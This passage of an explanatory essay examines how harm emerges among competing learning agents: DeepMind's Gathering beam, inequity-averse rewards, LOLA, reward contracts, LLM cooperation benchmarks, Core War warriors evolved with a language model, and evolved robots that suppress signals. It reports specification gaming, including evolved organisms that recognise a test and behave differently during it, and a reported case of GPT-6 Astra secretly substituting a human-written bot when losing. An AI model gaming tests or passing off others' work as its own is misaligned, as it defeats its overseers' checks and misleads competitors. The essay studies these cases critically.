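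*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems in Utrecht, complained that this was predictable, since some games favour cooperation and others don't. The post also swapped the two games' results. The complaint is partly fair, because the researchers chose the games. But a table of payoffs wouldn't have been enough to predict the difference, because both games contain prisoner's dilemmas and they differ in how hard each strategy is to carry out.

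This explanation needs a more direct test, such as giving the Gathering agents a beam that aims itself. If small networks fire less often because aiming is difficult, they should fire about as often as large ones with this beam.

### Were the agents aggressive?

Some press coverage made the result sound sinister. IBTimes UK asked in the headline of *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI* whether AIs would "become 'aggressive' or cooperate". Business Standard introduced the finding about larger networks with "Rather chillingly" and described the agents that had them as more intelligent. Leibo and colleagues had already used the word "aggressive" to describe how often agents used the beam.

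The word is harmless as a label for that number but misleading as a description of the agents' character. Nothing in the game causes pain, and a removed player keeps the reward it has earned and soon returns. The designers supplied the beam and made removing a rival its only use. Agents learned to fire it because doing so increased their reward, and the same learning algorithm produced much more peaceful agents when apples were plentiful. Those agents deserve no more credit for restraint than the others deserve blame, since shooting would not have increased their reward. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) gave a more sensible account of the larger networks' behaviour, explaining that aiming is complicated and that less capable agents tend to fall back on looking for apples.

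The incentive still matters because an agent would have the same reason for firing it if the beam did real damage, so long as the damage didn't lower the agent's own reward.

This is a case of instrumental harm. Training reinforced firing only because removing the rival let the shooter collect more apples, which raised its own reward. The agents fired in the same conditions they had trained in, so there is no sign of goal misgeneralisation. The objective doesn't seem misspecified either, because Leibo and colleagues wanted to see what selfish learners would do and weren't trying to train peaceful ones.

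Goal misgeneralisation could still occur in this game. An agent trained under scarcity might keep hunting its rival in a level full of apples and leave the apples uneaten, like the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Leibo and colleagues tested agents from scarce levels at other levels of abundance to estimate payoffs, but didn't report how often the agents fired there.

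### Adding envy and guilt to the reward

Researchers have since tried several ways to get selfish learners to show restraint. Much of this work uses two other games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river, and clearing waste earns no reward.

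Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward itself. They borrowed a formula from behavioural economics in which an agent dislikes unequal outcomes:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all agents j other than i. The α term penalises agent i for having less than others, which the researchers loosely call envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, which they call guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one agent had 4 apples and its only rival had 10, the first would score 4 − 5 × 6 = −26 and the rival would score 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7. In the games, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less over time.

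Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up consistently doing most of the cleaning. Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent out of five was enough to stop the group from overharvesting.

Envious agents fined others with a beam much like the one in Gathering. In these games, a hit takes 1 reward from the shooter and 50 from the target, so it narrows the gap between a poorer shooter and a richer target by 49. Envious agents learned to fine those that ate too much, which taught those agents to hold back, but the group lost a lot of reward to the fines. The envy term used by Hughes and colleagues resembles the reward in the lead race, where the designer rewarded each runner for its distance minus its rival's. It gave agents a reason to harm anyone who was ahead, which helped in Harvest because the agents that got ahead were mostly the greedy ones.

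That connection can fail when agents get different rewards for the same apple. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies a version of Harvest in which five agents get half the usual reward for an apple and five others get one and a half times as much. An envious agent of the original kind could fine agents that had eaten no more than their share. Selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, so guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group were guilty agents. The basic result also doesn't always carry over to new set-ups. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-agent Cleanup.

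The formula also requires every agent to see the others' rewards, which is unrealistic outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses what it sees others do to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates earned more in total than ones that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned more in total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. The agents still need to see one another's observations and actions during training, so the method would not suit rivals that keep those private.

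### Anticipating the opponent's learning

Another approach changes how agents learn without changing the reward. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent's parameters θ₂ were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make as it learns. Because that change depends on how the LOLA agent behaves, the agent can influence what its opponent learns.

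In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the opponent's last move) 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of ordinary learners. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 a round, and the ordinary pairs −1.98. A single LOLA agent also did better against an ordinary learner than another ordinary learner did, getting −1.28 rather than −1.99.

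In a harder game, agents earned 1 point for taking any coin, but their opponent lost 2 points if the coin was the opponent's colour. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That fell to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main limitations: it assumes the agent knows the opponent's learning rule, depends on very noisy estimates, and accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

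More recent work suggests that training against varied opponents can have much of the same effect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with memory of the whole game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which it was facing. These agents learned to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that were given their opponent's identity.

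In the proposed mechanism, playing against varied opponents teaches an agent to adapt during the game. This makes it open to extortion, where an opponent pushes it into cooperating while keeping more of the reward for itself. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately. They trained a new agent against a frozen adaptive one and found that it learned extortion. They then paired two extortionate agents, which became more cooperative.

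*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns both a cooperative and a hostile policy and switches between them depending on its opponent's behaviour. One such agent could get an ordinary learner to cooperate when it would otherwise have defected. The method is limited to two-player games, where it is obvious whom to punish. In a Harvest group of five, hostility towards one greedy agent could easily hurt the other three.

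### Binding contracts

The most direct remedy is to let agents agree to transfer reward to each other. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that transfers reward under stated conditions and takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes the reward they receive.

In the same prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. Without a contract, selfish players would both defect and get −2 each. A contract makes anyone who defects transfer 1.5 in reward to the other player. A lone defector and its victim then get −1.5 each, while two defectors still get −2 each because their transfers cancel out. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, so selfish players cooperate and get −1 each. Both therefore have reason to sign the contract.

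A contract could also stop the shooting in the invented apple game. Suppose an agent that removes its rival must give it 11 apples. When the supply is 1 apple a step, a lone shooter's total falls from 25 to 14, below the 15 it would get if neither agent fired. The victim's total rises from 2.5 to 13.5, above the 12.5 it would average by firing back. Any transfer above 10 apples removes both greed and fear as reasons to shoot.

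Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in games where agents can see everything and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, selfish players who act rationally at every stage will reach the highest possible total reward. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, they first exposed the agents to random contracts and then taught them which contracts to propose and accept. The agents' total reward at least matched that of a single controller trained to maximise it in every version of Harvest and Cleanup except two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way.

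The researchers designed the contract terms by hand, including what counts as overharvesting. In the theory, the agent that proposes the contract keeps all of the gain, and giving more agents the right to propose can lower the total reward. Agents can't break a contract, because the environment applies the payments automatically. Outside a simulation, someone would have to detect violations and collect the money.

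Contracts have worked well with language models, at least in simple games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas, scoring them from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). With nothing to support cooperation, the models averaged 7%. Repeated play with the same partner raised this to 59%, and a mediator that could act on the players' behalf raised it to 70%. Contracts, which the models proposed and voted on themselves, raised it to 80%. Showing models a detailed history of their partners' behaviour raised it to only 23%, although in theory this can also sustain full cooperation.

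Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models scored best. Without any mechanism, cooperation fell from an already low level because the more cooperative models disappeared. With contracts, it rose to almost 100%. Training or choosing a model purely for its own score therefore need not make it less cooperative, if the rules reward cooperation.

These games take only one move, so it is easy to specify which actions deserve a payment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to games like Gathering, where language models bargain while travelling towards a goal. Contracts the models negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Even recent models still find restraint difficult when they have no contracts and cannot communicate. In *OpenSocialJax*,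 Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that every team eventually used up the apples in a version of Harvest with hidden rules.

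## Evolved programs that win by crashing opponents

Gathering's designers included a beam that they knew agents could use to remove each other. In a 1997 student tournament, a program evolved a method that nobody had put into the game, removing opponents by making them run out of memory.

The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes that also includes robots whose signals misled their rivals. The final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin was a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe competition on an infinite board. Students could use any technique, and most wrote programs that searched possible moves. One entry used SANE, a method for evolving neural networks that researchers had also applied to the board game Othello.

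This network took the board as its input and gave its next move as its output. It evolved to open with a move very far away, which won a lot of games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

### How a distant move won games

The network could output such distant squares because its output units used an exponential function, which can produce a wide range of coordinates. If a unit outputs eˣ, then x = 3 gives a coordinate of about 20 and x = 20 gives about 485 million. Adding 0.7 to x doubles the coordinate, so a few modest mutations can shift a move very far across the board. Lehman and colleagues call these moves "nonexistent", although on an infinite board a distant square should be as legal as any other.

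A distant move is harmless unless the opponent stores the board wastefully. Suppose an opponent keeps a full square grid in memory, with one byte per square, and a piece is already at the origin. A move at (22,026, 22,026) then requires a grid of 22,027 × 22,027 squares, which takes about 485 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have needed two entries and could have kept playing.

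The forfeit rule counted an opponent's crash as a win, and selection favoured networks that won, whether by lining up five pieces or by forfeit. The network didn't need to represent memory or crashes for this to work. If one network in 1,000 happens to open with a distant move, and such networks win twice as often and leave twice as many copies as the rest, they make up about half the population after ten generations.

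The organisers could have blocked the strategy by limiting the coordinates or replaying any game that ended in a crash. Without such a rule, crashing an opponent raised the network's own fitness, just as shoving a rival did in the prize race, so the harm was instrumental. The objective was also misspecified in the broad sense, since the class presumably wanted programs that could play the game.

There is no sign of goal misgeneralisation, because the strategy won games in the conditions that selected it. It would have been interesting to pair the network with an opponent that stored only occupied squares, since a distant opening move effectively gives such an opponent a free turn. A network that kept making distant moves against this opponent would be a candidate for goal misgeneralisation if it could play properly, but merely incapable if it had never learned to play.

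Miikkulainen is one of the paper's authors, so the anecdote is first-hand, but it appeared more than twenty years after the class. It doesn't include win rates, the number of generations or a description of the opponents the network played while evolving. It is decent evidence that this kind of win can evolve, but it doesn't show how easily that happens.

### A game about crashing programs

The goal of Core War, a programming game from 1984, is to crash the opponent's program. Players write programs called warriors in a simple language, Redcode, and a simulated computer runs them in shared memory. The memory is a ring of addresses, typically 8,000, each holding one instruction. The simulator puts the warriors in random places and runs one instruction from each in turn. The last warrior still running wins.

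Any warrior can overwrite any address, including those that hold its opponent's code. The usual weapon is DAT, an instruction that ends any process that tries to execute it. Dwarf, a famously simple warrior, has only four lines. One holds a number that points to a target address, and the other three add 5 to that number, write a DAT at the new target, and jump back to repeat. Dwarf therefore bombs every fifth address. Because the memory size, 8,000, is a multiple of 5, Dwarf's own four lines always fall between the bombs, but any longer program that stays still will eventually be hit.

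Warriors can also take over an opponent's code. Imp is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address, so it moves steadily through memory. If it overwrites Dwarf, Dwarf's next jump will probably land on a copy of Imp, and from then on Dwarf behaves as a second Imp. More complex warriors scan memory for enemies before attacking, or copy themselves to several places so that one hit won't destroy every copy.

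*CodeClash* (2025), which tests language models as software developers, includes Core War among its contests and explicitly tells the models to eliminate rivals by making their code "self-terminate".

### Evolving warriors with a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the hypothesis that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their competitors.

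Each run starts with one warrior. The first round evolves a second warrior to beat it, the next evolves a third to do well against the first two, and so on. Earlier winners stay in the pool of opponents but never change.

Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites, a method that sorts warriors into a grid by their behaviour and keeps the best one in each cell. One axis is the number of threads a warrior starts to run its code in parallel, each with its own position in memory. The other is how much of the memory the warrior covers. The search picks a warrior from the grid at random, has the language model modify it, runs the new version in battles and keeps it if it beats the current occupant of its cell. Unusual warriors have time to improve because they don't have to compete with the best warrior overall. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the warriors' fitness dropped,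 especially in later rounds.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a short Redcode manual and a warrior's code, with an instruction to change the code in ways that might improve performance. The model didn't see the results of the battles, so it proposed plausible changes and selection determined which ones were kept. Larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests.

A battle between N warriors lasts up to T time steps and shares out N units of fitness. At each step, the warriors still running split N/T equally:

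Fitness of warrior i = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ / (A₁ + … + A_N)

Aᵢ is 1 while warrior i is running and 0 afterwards, and the sum is over the time steps. In a battle between two warriors over 80,000 steps, each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one crashes the other after 20,000 steps, it scores 0.25 for the steps when both were running and 1.5 for the steps when it ran alone, a total of 1.75. The crashed warrior scores 0.25.

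An opponent's survival therefore lowers a warrior's score, as a rival's progress did in the lead race, but here the designers intended this.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues began with single rounds, each against one of 294 human-written warriors. Without evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average, and a set of eight attempts beat 22.1% between them. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each target, the warriors together beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%.

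Those last two figures overstate how well individual warriors did. A human warrior counts as beaten if any evolved warrior beats it, and one of the evolved warriors had evolved specifically to beat it. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human ones. Like the agent that had met only reliable partners, these warriors had evolved against one kind of opponent, and most did poorly against others.

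Running more rounds produced better generalists. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human warriors and tested each round's winner one-on-one against 317 human warriors. The average share of these that the winners beat or tied rose over the rounds, even in runs where each new warrior faced only the previous winner. One evolved warrior beat 80.13% of the human warriors and beat or tied 84.54%, but it was chosen as an example of strong performance, so it isn't typical.

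Keeping old opponents in the pool did help in another way, by reducing cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when warriors faced up to ten earlier winners than when they faced only the latest one.

Warriors from the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which the researchers measured by scores against each human opponent, but not in source code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution in biology, where unrelated species evolve eyes or wings by different genetic routes. The convergence was weak and did not appear in every run. On the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour within each run also changed more slowly in later rounds, partly because the newest winner makes up a shrinking share of the opposition, from half in round 2 to a tenth in round 10.

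The runs may converge partly because their opponents do, so their convergence does not necessarily point to a universally good strategy. In round 1, each run's only opponent is a different human program, but by round 10, nine of the ten opponents come from the same language model. Repeating the experiment with a different model in each run would help to test this explanation. *DEI* (2026) combines several models, but they share their round winners, which would make their influences hard to separate.

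The finding about source code also depends on how the researchers measured it. They used a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a passage of text. Two warriors with nearly identical instructions could get different embeddings if the language model had given them different names and comments.

### Who asked for the destruction?

Core War's designers made destroying the opponent the goal, so evolution only had to find ways to do it. Warriors that started many threads tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop every thread to win, and one evolved warrior combined self-copying with bombing. A warrior that crashes its opponent is therefore poor evidence that competition tends to produce harmful behaviour. In the tic-tac-toe class, by contrast, the goal was only to win, and the rules allowed a kind of win that nobody had imagined.

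The experiment is more useful for studying how an arms race develops once someone has started it. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, an account for general readers, suggests that such simulations could inform cybersecurity and help people test systems before deployment. It notes as a limitation that each run follows a single line of descent, whereas real competitors adapt at the same time.

Even in Core War, some exploits fell outside the game. Kumar and colleagues had to modify their simulator to handle "edge cases exploited by LLMs", including runaway growth that produced extremely large integers. They don't report whether these exploits won any battles. The case still closely resembles the tic-tac-toe network, because the rule allowing any attack inside the simulated computer was never meant to cover attacks on the program that simulates it.

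Harm can also evolve when nobody has set a task. Lehman and colleagues describe Tierra, a system that Tom Ray developed in 1990, in which small programs copied themselves in a shared memory. It had no explicit fitness function, so there was no objective to misspecify. Copying introduced errors, and the system removed the oldest and most faulty programs. Some programs lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead, so they were shorter and took less computation to copy. Others evolved immunity to these parasites. Hyperparasites then evolved, which captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Programs that took resources from others left more copies of themselves, so the harm was instrumental in much the same sense as in Gathering.

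### Are these just software bugs?

A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that the tic-tac-toe case shows only that some students managed memory badly, and nothing about competition. The opponents' programs were fragile, and Lehman and colleagues classify the case as "unintended debugging" rather than as an example of a misspecified fitness function.

But selection makes a bug matter much more than it would in ordinary use. A person playing five-in-a-row has no reason to place a piece millions of squares away, so they might never discover the fault. An evolving population tries many odd moves and copies whatever wins. Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. Also in 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. Almost immediately, the evolved programs got near-perfect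 scores by applying forces so large that the simulator's numbers rolled over to zero, which the scoring treated as a gentle landing. Agents playing hide-and-seek later exploited flaws in simulated physics too.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, answer the objection more directly. They count the environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward, and argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption rather than the bug itself. Their example is a traffic management system whose designers assume, perhaps without noticing, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. The tic-tac-toe students similarly assumed that moves would stay near the other pieces. Real software is full of such assumptions, so the problem doesn't disappear outside simulators. The problem needn't involve a crash either. Kotzer (2026), in *AI Made StarCraft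 Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra substituted a bot written by people when it was losing a StarCraft contest.

Patching often works. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, fixed flaws in the simulated physics and then got creatures that moved realistically. Other cases took several attempts. To stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, Charles Ofria tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating during the test. When Ofria randomised the inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. Tracking replication rates along each line of descent finally worked.

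It is harder to say how often evolution finds loopholes. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection. The stories come from many different systems, which is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one badly written simulator. But nobody would have submitted a run in which a network learned to play tic-tac-toe as intended, so the collection doesn't show how many runs went as planned. The paper's conclusion that surprises are common rather than exceptional therefore goes further than the collection can support.

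The published record has the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues note that papers usually report the final successful experiment, so exploits that researchers patched along the way tend to go unreported. They suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, but this would still rely on self-reports. Counting every exploit in a set of runs chosen in advance would give a better estimate. A project like *Digital Red Queen*, with 96 comparable runs and a simulator that needed patching, would be a good place to start.

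## Evolved robots that mislead their rivals

Agents can harm their rivals without attacking them, by controlling what information they get. Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and colleagues in Lausanne evolved small robots that competed for food, and under some conditions the robots evolved to stop showing a light that would have led others to the food. This is much better evidence than an anecdote about a student tournament, because the researchers varied the conditions systematically and ran each one many times.

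Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots at a time in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the other robots could see. Using the light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food did, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

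Each robot's controller was a tiny neural network with ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, one for each of the robot's two tracks and one for its light. The strengths of the 30 connections made up the robot's genome. Evolution started from random genomes and ran for 500 generations in simulation, with 1,000 robots in 100 groups. The evolved controllers produced the same behaviour in real robots.

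### Same score, different competitors

Floreano and colleagues scored all the robots in the same way and varied only how they chose parents and grouped the offspring. Under individual selection, the 200 best robots out of 1,000 became parents. Under group selection, the parents were all the robots in the 20 best groups, whatever their own scores. Related groups contained ten identical copies of one genome, while unrelated groups were random mixtures. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times and repeated them with the blue lights disabled for comparison.

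| Group members | Selection | What evolved | Average score compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Between groups | Light at the food (12 runs) or at the poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Identical | Between individuals | Similar signals, but weaker ones at the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Between groups | Similar signals, but weaker ones at the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Between individuals | Light mainly away from the food | Lower |

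Among identical robots under group selection, signalling at the poison was an honest warning, and in seven of the eight runs where they did this, the robots evolved to avoid blue light. In the 12 runs where they signalled at the food, they evolved to approach blue light. Signalling at the food led to scores about 30% higher, but no run switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that began lighting up at the food among others that avoided blue light would have driven them away from the food. In the two other helpful treatments, robots that had found the poison lit up only about a fifth of the time, and four runs switched to signalling at the food.

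Unrelated robots under individual selection lit up mainly when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, reports that these groups scored 4.7% lower than groups with disabled lights.

### How the light became less informative

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) investigated why robots kept following such a poor guide. They first forced unrelated robots to flash at random, with their lights on half the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, the crowd around it made that part of the arena bluer. After nine generations, robots were attracted to blue light, although none had evolved to signal. Biologists call such accidental information a cue.

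The researchers then let the use of the light evolve. To measure how much it revealed, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue and recorded how often the food was in each. Their index is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p_q log p_q

p_q is the share of the time that the food was in the quarter ranked q, and H_max is the value of H when all four shares are equal. The index is 0 if the light reveals nothing about where the food is and 1 if it reveals the direction perfectly. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. For comparison, an index of 0.12 would result if the food were in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

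By then, a robot that lit up at the food was attracting competitors. Robots that stayed dark there scored better and left more offspring, so the light became less informative over the next 30 generations. After generation 52, robots were clearly less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

The signal didn't disappear, because selection against it depended on other robots responding to it. As the light became less informative, robots evolved to be less attracted to it, so a robot that lit up at the food drew fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. Mutations kept producing such robots, and selection was now too weak to remove them all. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

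Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by making it 100 times rarer from generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, as the explanation predicts. But the light revealed the food's position just as well as before, because with fewer harmful mutations more robots reached the food, and their greater number made up for each one lighting up less.

It is less clear why having lights lowered the average score. Mitri attributes the drop to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which scored close to zero. By a rough calculation, these robots would explain only about half of the 4.7% drop, since replacing 2.3% of a population with robots that score almost nothing lowers the average by little more than 2%.

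### When selection favours harming a rival

Hiding the food raised a robot's own score by keeping competitors away. Selection can also favour harm that lowers the harmer's own score, because reproduction often depends on how an agent does compared with others. This can happen even without the scarcity that made shooting worthwhile in Gathering.

Suppose n agents each have a payoff of w and leave copies in proportion to their share of the total. One agent pays c to reduce one rival's payoff by d. Its share becomes

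(w − c) / (nw − c − d)

Its share was 1/n before, so it gains if n(w − c) > nw − c − d. This simplifies to

d > (n − 1)c

With two agents, w = 10, c = 1 and d = 3, the total payoff falls from 20 to 16 units. The harmer ends up with 9 of those 16, so its share rises from 50% to 56.25%.

In a group of four, the same act leaves the harmer with 9 of 36 units, the same quarter share it started with. In a group of ten, its share falls from 10% to 9.4%, while each of the eight bystanders rises to 10.4%. Weakening one rival helps all the other competitors, but only the harmer gives up units to do it. In larger groups, the harmer must therefore do more damage for each unit it gives up in order to raise its share. Group size doesn't matter if the harm hits every rival at once. If each of the n − 1 rivals loses d, the harmer's share rises whenever d is greater than its own loss, c.

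Most evolutionary models compare each strategy's payoff with the average of a very large population, so a strategy cannot gain by lowering its own payoff to harm a rival. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes an alternative by Morgan and Steiglitz, in which a strategy spreads according to the difference between its own payoff and its opponent's. This resembles the case of two agents, where an agent that loses 1 to make its rival lose 3 gains an advantage of 2. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models bargaining over how to split a sum. Spiteful strategies in this model likewise became rarer in larger populations when selection was strong.

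### What relatedness changes

Biologists usually analyse such behaviour with Hamilton's rule, which predicts that selection favours an act if −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B the effect on the recipient and R their relatedness. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, give a version for harm directed at random members of a population. If relatedness is measured against the whole population, including the actor, a rival is slightly less similar to the actor than average, so R = −1/(n − 1). Substituting B = −d and C = c gives d > (n − 1)c again.

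Patel and colleagues argue that this harm is selfish rather than spiteful, because the actor shares in the benefit of weaker competition. In their models, true spite, which reduces the actor's own lifetime success, can evolve only if the actor singles out less related victims and so helps its relatives. However, in the more recent model in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals can evolve to damage later generations' environment at a cost to themselves and without choosing their victims, even in local populations of 50.

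Relatedness protects a victim only if the victim is more closely related to the harmer than the competitors who would gain are. This was true of the identical robots, whose competitors were mostly in the other 99 groups. If all n agents are equally related without being identical, the condition for harm to be favoured stays the same, because the victim is as likely to share the harmer's genes as the bystanders who benefit.

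Individual selection ranked all 1,000 robots together, so lowering the scores of nine group members did little for a robot's rank against the other 990. Hiding is therefore better explained by the direct benefit of less crowding than by the gain in rank from lowering rivals' scores. As an invented example, suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 2 points and the rest of its group gains 6 in total. If the robots are unrelated, selection favours staying dark. If they are identical copies, their shared genome gains 4 points overall, so selection favours lighting up. By Hamilton's rule, selection in this example favours lighting up once relatedness exceeds one third.

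Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested intermediate levels of relatedness. They used individual selection and groups of eight robots, with 30 runs at each of five levels from 0 to 1. More closely related robots evolved more reliable signals (a correlation of 0.58) and scored higher (0.64). When the researchers made robots blind to blue light, the correlation between relatedness and score fell to 0.12, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that relatedness improved scores through its effect on the signals.

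Selection between groups instead compares their total payoffs. In the example with two agents, the harmer does better than its partner, but their combined payoff of 16 is lower than a peaceful pair's 20. This explains why even unrelated robots evolved helpful signals under group selection.

Who competes with whom also matters in experiments with living organisms. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (2011), bacteria with spiteful genes did better when competition was local rather than global and when relatedness was intermediate rather than high.

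### Is "deception" the right word?

In 2007 the researchers called the behaviour of the unrelated robots deceptive, but their 2009 paper is about "information suppression". A popular account of the later paper, National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, kept the more dramatic language of deception.

There is a reasonable case for using the word "deception" here, since biologists often define it by its evolved effect. Mitri, for example, counts a signal as deceptive if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that don't receive it. Great tits give false alarm calls that scare others away from crowded food. The birds that fly away lose their meal whatever the caller is thinking, and we can explain why the behaviour persists without knowing what that is.

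In ordinary speech, though, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false. A network with 30 connections and no intermediate layer has no plausible way to represent another robot's beliefs. Calling it deceptive could also lead people to expect too much of it, for example that it would find another way to mislead its rivals if someone removed the light. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* deals with a similar ambiguity by separating evolutionary spite, defined by its effects on reproduction, from psychological spite. The same distinction would work for deception, and the robots' behaviour could count only as the evolutionary kind.

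It is doubtful that the robots misled their rivals at all. Their use of light fell overall, and most of all near the food, which looks more like withholding information than giving false information. The remaining light was still a weak guide to the food's location. Mitri's thesis presents suppressing information as an alternative to deception. However, in the 2010 experiment, unrelated robots that could see blue light scored lower than those that could not, which suggests that seeing it hurt them. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the blind robots' lights giving away more about the food, but blind robots could not have used that information.

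Comparing how often sighted and blind populations light up away from the food could show whether the robots lure their rivals or only conceal the food. A lure gives no advantage if no robot can see it, so extra light in the sighted population would suggest luring. If the sighted population differed only in producing less light at the food, "concealment" would be the better word.

### Where the robots fit

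Hiding food is instrumental harm, because the fitness score counted only a robot's own time at the food and the poison, and a robot raised that score by keeping its light off so that fewer rivals crowded the food. The robots hid food in the same arena where they had evolved, so the hiding is not evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

Someone who wanted productive groups could reasonably call the objective misspecified in the broad sense. Fixing it would not require a new scoring rule, since the same rule produced helpful signals when the researchers selected whole groups or filled each group with copies of the same robot. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a 2025 review, makes the more general point that a swarm does its assigned task better when each robot's interests are closer to the group's.

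The robots that followed the light are more likely to show goal misgeneralisation. A good candidate would be a robot from a run where blue meant food, moved into a group where blue meant poison. If it drove competently to the poison and stayed there as long as the others kept their lights on, it would resemble the agent that followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere. The robots in the 2009 experiment don't qualify, because the light still carried some information and their attraction to it weakened as it became less useful.

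## Hide-and-seek players that exploited the simulator

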